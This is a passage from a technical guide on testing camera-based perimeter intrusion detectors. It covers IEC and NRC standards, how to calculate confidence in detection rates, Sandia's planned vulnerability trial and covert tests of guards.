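The standard divides testing into three parts. The first covers "core" capabilities, such as classifying objects and detecting their direction of movement. The second covers "complex" capabilities, which combine the core ones to recognise events such as perimeter intrusion, loitering and "person down". The third is the degree of difficulty, which depends on conditions such as extreme weather, camera shake and how much of the target is hidden.

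The IEC names only two of the unusual behaviours discussed so far in its scope: a person on the ground and a partly hidden target. A "person down" test is also a poor substitute for testing with a rolling intruder. A system might pass it by following an upright person until they collapse, as the fall detectors described earlier do, and still miss somebody who enters the frame lying flat.

The standard includes crawling and rolling only through i-LIDS, if at all. According to the contents list of the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), the standard reproduces the i-LIDS sterile-zone definition in an annex marked "informative", which means that the annex offers guidance but sets no requirement. Other informative annexes describe Chinese and Korean collections of test footage. Two systems with the same grade may therefore have been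 tested on different intruders if their testers used different footage.

The standard also describes filters that remove objects by size or width-to-height ratio. If a system was graded with such a filter off, its grade may not apply to people lying down once an installer turns the filter on.

A buyer offered a system graded under IEC 62676-6 should ask which test sequences the laboratory played, which filters were on, and how many of the crawling and rolling intruders the system detected. If the supplier cannot answer the last question, the grade is not evidence that the system detects people who crawl or roll.

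## Live trials with people trying to get in undetected

In a live intruder trial, people try to cross the protected area while the system runs. Unlike the actors in recorded footage, they can try anything they think of, and they do it in front of the site's own cameras. Some of the most useful public guidance on running such trials comes from nuclear security, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published advice on perimeter alarms since 1975.

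### Defining the intruder

The NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997) describes the intruder as a person weighing at least 35 kilograms who runs, walks, crawls, jumps or rolls through the perimeter. The NRC presumes that this person is determined and knowledgeable.

It also specifies speeds of about five metres a second for a runner and three centimetres a second for someone crawling or rolling, who needs more than three minutes to cross a six-metre strip. A tester who scrambles across in ten seconds may set off an alarm that a slow crawler would not, because background subtraction gradually absorbs anything that barely moves into the background.

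None of the five movements involves a disguise, such as carrying a box or a fir tree. Yet the NRC elsewhere names deceit, along with stealth and force, as a tactic that a site's detection must address. An owner worried about disguises has to add them to the tests.

The NRC calls an alarm "false" only if it has no apparent cause. An alarm with a harmless cause, such as a fox, is a "nuisance" alarm. The design goal is at most one of each per zone per day. A two-kilometre perimeter divided into 100-metre zones could produce 40 unnecessary alarms a day and still meet the goal.

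This guidance predates modern person detectors. In 2020, the NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* found it technically out of date, partly because new technologies need different tests. A draft revision, the NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), kept the same test numbers. As of September 2026, the 1997 edition was still the latest one issued, according to the NRC's *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*.

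Both versions set specifications for microwave beams, buried cables, taut wires and several other sensors, but not for camera software. The NRC will consider a sensor type they don't cover only after both the site operator and a qualified independent body, such as a national laboratory, have tested it.

### Fixing the settings first

The owner should choose the software version, alarm threshold and filters before the trial and keep them unchanged until it ends. If the supplier lowers the threshold for the week of the trial, the system may detect everyone who crawls, but then miss people crawling once the supplier raises the threshold again to stop complaints about false alarms from foxes.

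The owner has to count false alarms at the same settings. If they occur independently at an average of r a day, the chance of having none in T days is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when r is about 3/T. Three days without a false alarm therefore support a claim, with 95% confidence, that they average no more than one a day. To support a claim of no more than one a week, the owner needs 21 days without any.

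These periods are too short because false alarms cluster in bad weather, so a dry fortnight in June is a poor guide to how many will occur in November. The NRC recommends collecting data for the first year after installation and then setting rates for the site.

The trial plan should also specify how soon an alarm must come to count as a detection. It should include a comparison group of people who walk across upright, which no account of the Squad X test mentions.

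The order of the crossings should be random. If testers always walk in the morning and crawl in the afternoon, a lower detection rate for crawling might be due to the position of the sun. The NRC gives the same reason for testing a site's perimeter segments in random order.

### How many crossings are enough

Suppose the system detects a share p of intruders, and each crossing is independent of the others. The chance that it detects all n of them is pⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

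p = 0.05^(1/n).

If the true detection rate were lower than this, a perfect result would happen less than 5% of the time. The formula therefore gives a lower bound on the detection rate with 95% confidence.

| Crossings, all detected | Lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 61% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

The NRC's design goal is a detection rate of 90% with 95% confidence. In its model test, someone crosses each perimeter segment 30 times, one more than the formula requires, and the system must detect every crossing. Thirty detections without a miss are not enough to show that the detection rate is above about 90%, even if the true rate is higher.

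If the system misses somebody and the staff find nothing wrong with it, the NRC allows ten more crossings, and then another ten. The site passes with one miss in 40 or two in 50. To calculate the confidence for these results, add up the chances that a system with a 90% detection rate would miss at most k of n intruders,

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

and subtract the total from 1. C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n crossings are misses.

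| Misses | Crossings in the NRC's test | Confidence that the rate is at least 90% | Crossings needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 95.8% | 29 |
| 1 | 40 | 92.0% | 46 |
| 2 | 50 | 88.8% | 61 |

The extra rounds also give a weak system several chances to pass. A system that detects exactly 90% of intruders has about a 4% chance of passing in the first 30 crossings, but about a 14% chance of passing by the end of the third round. An owner who wants 95% confidence should decide in advance how many misses to allow and use the numbers in the last column.

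A more serious problem is that the 30 crossings are split among all applicable types of movement. If testers divide them equally among five types, each type gets six crossings, and a system that detects only 70% of people rolling would still detect all six about 12% of the time. The NRC partly addresses this by asking testers to find the most vulnerable part of each segment and to try the approach that is hardest to detect more often.

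Testing every combination of conditions separately soon takes a lot of time. Five behaviours, three distances and four light conditions make 60 combinations. With 29 crossings per combination, that is 1,740 crossings. At five minutes each, they take 145 hours, or about 18 working days.

Even a good system would probably fail such a trial if a single miss counted as failure. If it detected 99% of intruders in every combination, it would still miss about 17 of the 1,740, and about 15 of the 60 combinations would include at least one miss.

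The calculations also assume that the crossings are independent, so the number of testers matters as well as the number of crossings. Suppose a system always misses the same fifth of people, perhaps because of their build or clothing, and always detects the rest. If one randomly chosen tester makes all 30 crossings, the system has an 80% chance of detecting every crossing. If 30 randomly chosen testers make one crossing each, the chance is about 0.1%.

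### Why cameras need human testers

Live trials take a lot of staff time, can expose testers to hazardous environments, and give results that vary with the people and methods involved. Sandia listed these problems in *Intrusion Detection Sensor Testing Tools* (1994) and developed tools to help. One substitute for a crawling person is an aluminium sphere on a rope.

*Plan for the Vulnerability Analysis of Deliberate Motion Analytics Algorithm* (Russell, 2025) uses a sphere 12 inches across in place of people crawling, jumping or rolling in radar tests. The sphere has an estimated radar cross section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar, of 0.07 square metres. The estimate is 0.1 for a person crawling on their belly and 0.3 for one on hands and knees, so a radar that detects the sphere should also detect the person. Russell expects people jumping or rolling to reflect more than the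 sphere as well.

That reasoning does not apply to cameras. The system in Russell's plan combines radar and lidar with a thermal camera and video analytics. A metal ball has no limbs or body heat, so a person detector should ignore it. Any alarm from the combined system may therefore come entirely from the radar and lidar. Testing the camera requires people who crawl and roll.

*Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), a technical report for the NRC, includes tests for other sensors, such as a sphere test for microwave sensors and a "duck walk" for buried cables. It has a section on video motion detection but none on detectors trained to recognize people.

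Human testers don't perfectly match the intruder either. Russell notes that people who weigh only 35 kilograms are hard to find, so the testers are larger. A camera's owner can partly correct for this by having testers stay farther away. Someone 1.75 metres tall at 50 metres fills about as much of the image height as someone 1.4 metres tall at 40 metres, though their proportions differ and fog affects the farther person more.

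### Letting testers improvise

The confidence calculations apply only to attempts like those in the trial. If 299 people walk, run or crawl across a strip and the system detects them all, the owner can claim a detection rate of at least 99% for that mixture of approaches. The result puts no lower limit on the detection rate for an untested approach, such as two people moving under a cardboard box, which an intruder could choose to use.

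After the scripted crossings, the owner should bring in testers who have no connection with the developer and let them try to get in however they like. Developers tend to test for the problems they already know about. They may also have used their own staff in the training footage, which would make those people easier to detect.

A scripted trial estimates how often the system detects a particular behaviour under particular conditions. In an unscripted trial, a single miss can reveal a weakness that nobody had put in the script. Unscripted trials can't provide a detection rate for intruders in general, because the testers choose their methods, learn from each attempt and may all pursue the same weakness. If they fail to get through, they may not have thought of a method that works.

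In the Squad X game, the methods the Marines used were much more informative than the number who got through. If eight independent attempts all avoid detection, the detection rate p satisfies (1 − p)⁸ ≥ 0.05 with 95% confidence, so p is below about 31%. But two of the Marines somersaulted and two shared a box. Counting each pair as one attempt leaves at most six, which raises the limit to 39%. All of them also faced the same prototype on the same day, so there were probably fewer than six independent attempts.

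Sandia planned a more systematic free trial of Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA), its software for combining sensors. Earlier tests had gone well, but when Sandia presented them to the NRC in July 2024, the regulator wanted to know whether they had overlooked any unacceptable vulnerabilities. Russell describes a trial in three parts:

1. Sandia checks that the equipment works with a small set of scripted crossings. Testers walk, run and drag the sphere across the detection zone at 11 points, ten metres apart. Sandia then records false alarms.
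2. A team of Sandia security specialists and the algorithm's developers discusses possible ways through, tries them and records the results on video. The team may repeat this several times.
3. Outside specialists do the same over about a month. Russell considers the NRC's participation essential and also plans to invite teams from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and other national laboratories.

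The ground is deliberately rough, with grass three to six inches high instead of the graded gravel of a normal two-fence perimeter. If travel budgets are cut, Russell's plan is for outside specialists to suggest attacks by video call and for Sandia's staff to carry them out. This would still provide new ideas, but Sandia's staff might perform the attacks less skilfully or give up sooner than the specialists would.

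Sandia briefs the outside specialists on the sensors and the algorithm before testing. This fits the NRC's assumption of a knowledgeable intruder and lets the teams spend the month looking for weaknesses instead of learning how the system works. A warehouse owner more worried about opportunists could start with testers who know nothing about the system, then brief them and let them try again. If they get through only after the briefing, the weakness is real but harder for a casual intruder to find.

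Sandia planned the outside tests for March or April 2026 and does not appear to have published the results. Russell expects any vulnerabilities to be classified. This is sensible for a nuclear plant, but it means other camera users may learn little from the trial.

### After the system misses someone

The testers should save video of every miss, along with the time, weather, route, settings and the detector's intermediate results. Someone can then check whether the detector missed the person, a filter deleted the detection, or the alarm rule rejected the track. Sandia plans a similar check to separate the sensors' limitations from the algorithm's. A miss by one sensor may not matter if another sensor detects the intruder.

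The developer needs enough detail to repair the fault, but Sandia may have difficulty providing it. The staff of Management Sciences Inc., the small company that wrote the code, do not have security clearances, so if the vulnerabilities are classified, the programmers may not be allowed to know what they have to fix. Russell planned to raise this with the classification officials before the trial. A commercial site could probably solve this with a confidentiality agreement.

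The repaired system then needs testing with both scripted crossings and free attempts. The scripted crossings show whether the repair has damaged something that worked before. New testers should make the free attempts, because developers may have trained the detector on footage of the earlier attempts. A detector that now recognises two particular men under a brown box might still miss two women behind a sheet of plywood.

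Russell plans to repeat the scripted crossings after any change to the DMA software. With only 11 crossings of each type, this test can reveal a serious fault but could easily miss a modest one. If a change reduced the detection rate for one type from 100% to 90%, the system would still detect all 11 about 31% of the time. Russell acknowledges that a more rigorous performance test would need 30 or more.

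The NRC asks for new performance tests after repairs and periods out of service, and at least twice a year. A detector also needs new tests after retraining, even if the camera has never been switched off, because retraining can change how well the detector picks up crawling people without changing its advertised accuracy.

Sandia faces this problem on a larger scale because it planned to start rewriting DMA from Python into a more robust language, such as C++ or Rust, in the same financial year as the vulnerability trial. The version that the outside teams attack may therefore differ from the one that sites eventually install.

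Recordings can make retesting much cheaper. If the owner keeps the video from every crossing in the first trial, the supplier can run the new software on all of it overnight. The results should be compared crossing by crossing, because both versions could detect 58 of 60 intruders but miss different people. Live testers can then concentrate on the crossings where the results changed, plus a random sample of the rest. They still have to try some new approaches, since the supplier may have trained the new software on the old recordings.

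The NRC allows a challenging test of each segment every week instead of large trials every six months. A segment needs 50 detections in 52 weeks. This spreads the crossings over all seasons, but with two misses it gives only about 90% confidence in a 90% detection rate. It also works poorly for software that changes often. If the supplier updates the detector every three months, each version gets only 13 crossings. Even if the detector catches all 13, the results support a detection rate of only 79%.

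### Choosing the most useful crossings

Few owners can run 1,740 crossings, and spreading them evenly is wasteful if the system already detects people walking nearby in daylight. *Characterization of Intrusion Detection System Performance using Design of Experiments* (Mitchiner, Snell and Griffin, 2007) proposes planned experiments that vary several conditions at once. Three crossings for each of the 60 combinations of behaviour, distance and light add up to 180, which still gives 36 for each behaviour, 60 for each distance and 45 for each light condition.

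If the system detects all 36 people who roll, the lower bound on the detection rate for rolling is 92%, averaged over the distances and light conditions in the trial. But only three of those crossings are at the far end of the strip at night. A system that detects half the people who roll there at night would still detect all three one time in eight. The smaller trial can therefore show which behaviours or conditions reduce detection overall, but it can miss a particular combination that the system detects poorly.

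In an adaptive search, testers use these results to decide where to test next. They return to the combinations where the system missed someone or detected them late, and try variations such as a slower crawl or a different route. The NRC's advice to attempt the hardest approach more often is a simple version of this.

A combination can produce a miss by chance, even if the system is no weaker there than elsewhere. If the system detected 90% of intruders in every combination, about 16 of the 60 combinations would show at least one miss after three crossings each. The owner should therefore use the first round to choose the suspicious combinations, then measure their detection rates with a fresh set of crossings. Including the original misses would make the chosen combinations look worse than they are.

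Computer simulation can help narrow down which crossings to test live. It is less suited to estimating how often they would succeed, because the choice of computer-generated figures affected the results as much as their posture did in the tests by Agarwal and colleagues. If a simulation identifies the six weakest combinations, testing each with 29 live crossings would take 174 crossings in total, a tenth of the full trial.

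Like scripted trials, searches and simulations are limited to the possibilities somebody has defined. A program that varies posture, distance and lighting will never test the cardboard box unless it can also place a box in the scene. The free attempts should therefore come early enough to influence the later scripted ones. If a tester gets through behind a wheeled bin, the owner can add bins to the script and measure how often hiding behind one works.

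A small site could start with 29 scripted crossings, all using the behaviour that worries its owner most. At five minutes each, these would take about two and a half hours. Several outsiders could then have the rest of the day to improvise. The scripted crossings would need to involve several people, and they would support a claim only for that day's conditions. The exercise would still be a much better check than the installer's usual walk across the yard.

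### Tests the guards do not expect

Everyone on duty usually knows about a live trial in advance. In the NRC's ordinary weekly test, the tester notifies the alarm stations before crossing the detection zone. This avoids an unnecessary response, but a guard who expects an alarm will probably notice it and take it seriously.

*Security Technology Testing and Evaluation Manual* (Aragon, Baum and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between the probabilities that a sensor responds to an intruder, that the alarm reaches the control room, and that someone correctly identifies its cause. In an invented example, a camera system responds to 95% of intruders, 99% of its alarms arrive, and operators recognise the intruder in 80% of the clips. If these chances are independent, operators recognise about 75% of intruders (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.80), but a trial that counted only the alarms reaching the control room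 would give a detection rate of 94%.

Operators may recognize an even smaller share of people who crawl, because they can mistake them for animals. If so, improving the detector would help less than the trial suggests.

A covert test measures how operators respond as well as whether the system detects an intruder, because the operators don't know the test is taking place. The owner arranges for someone to cross the monitored area during an ordinary shift, after the usual false alarms from animals and rain, and records whether anyone responds and how long they take. The test also shows whether an installer has raised the detection threshold or turned on a size filter since the last trial without telling the owner.

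Covert tests are too disruptive to run often. One a month gives 12 crossings a year, and even if all 12 are detected, that shows with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is at least 78%. Covert tests are better for checking whether the main trial's results still hold in daily use. If the main trial showed a detection rate of at least 95% but guards fail to respond to three of the next 12 covert crossings, the owner should investigate at once.

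Live trials can also be dangerous, because a guard may use force against someone who appears to be a real intruder. The NRC recommends that a member of the security staff keep the area under observation throughout any test. If the test is covert, a supervisor outside the control room should know the time and route and be able to call off the response. At a site with armed guards or a direct police alarm, it may be safer to test the operators with recorded clips of earlier intruders, mixed in with the night's real alarms.
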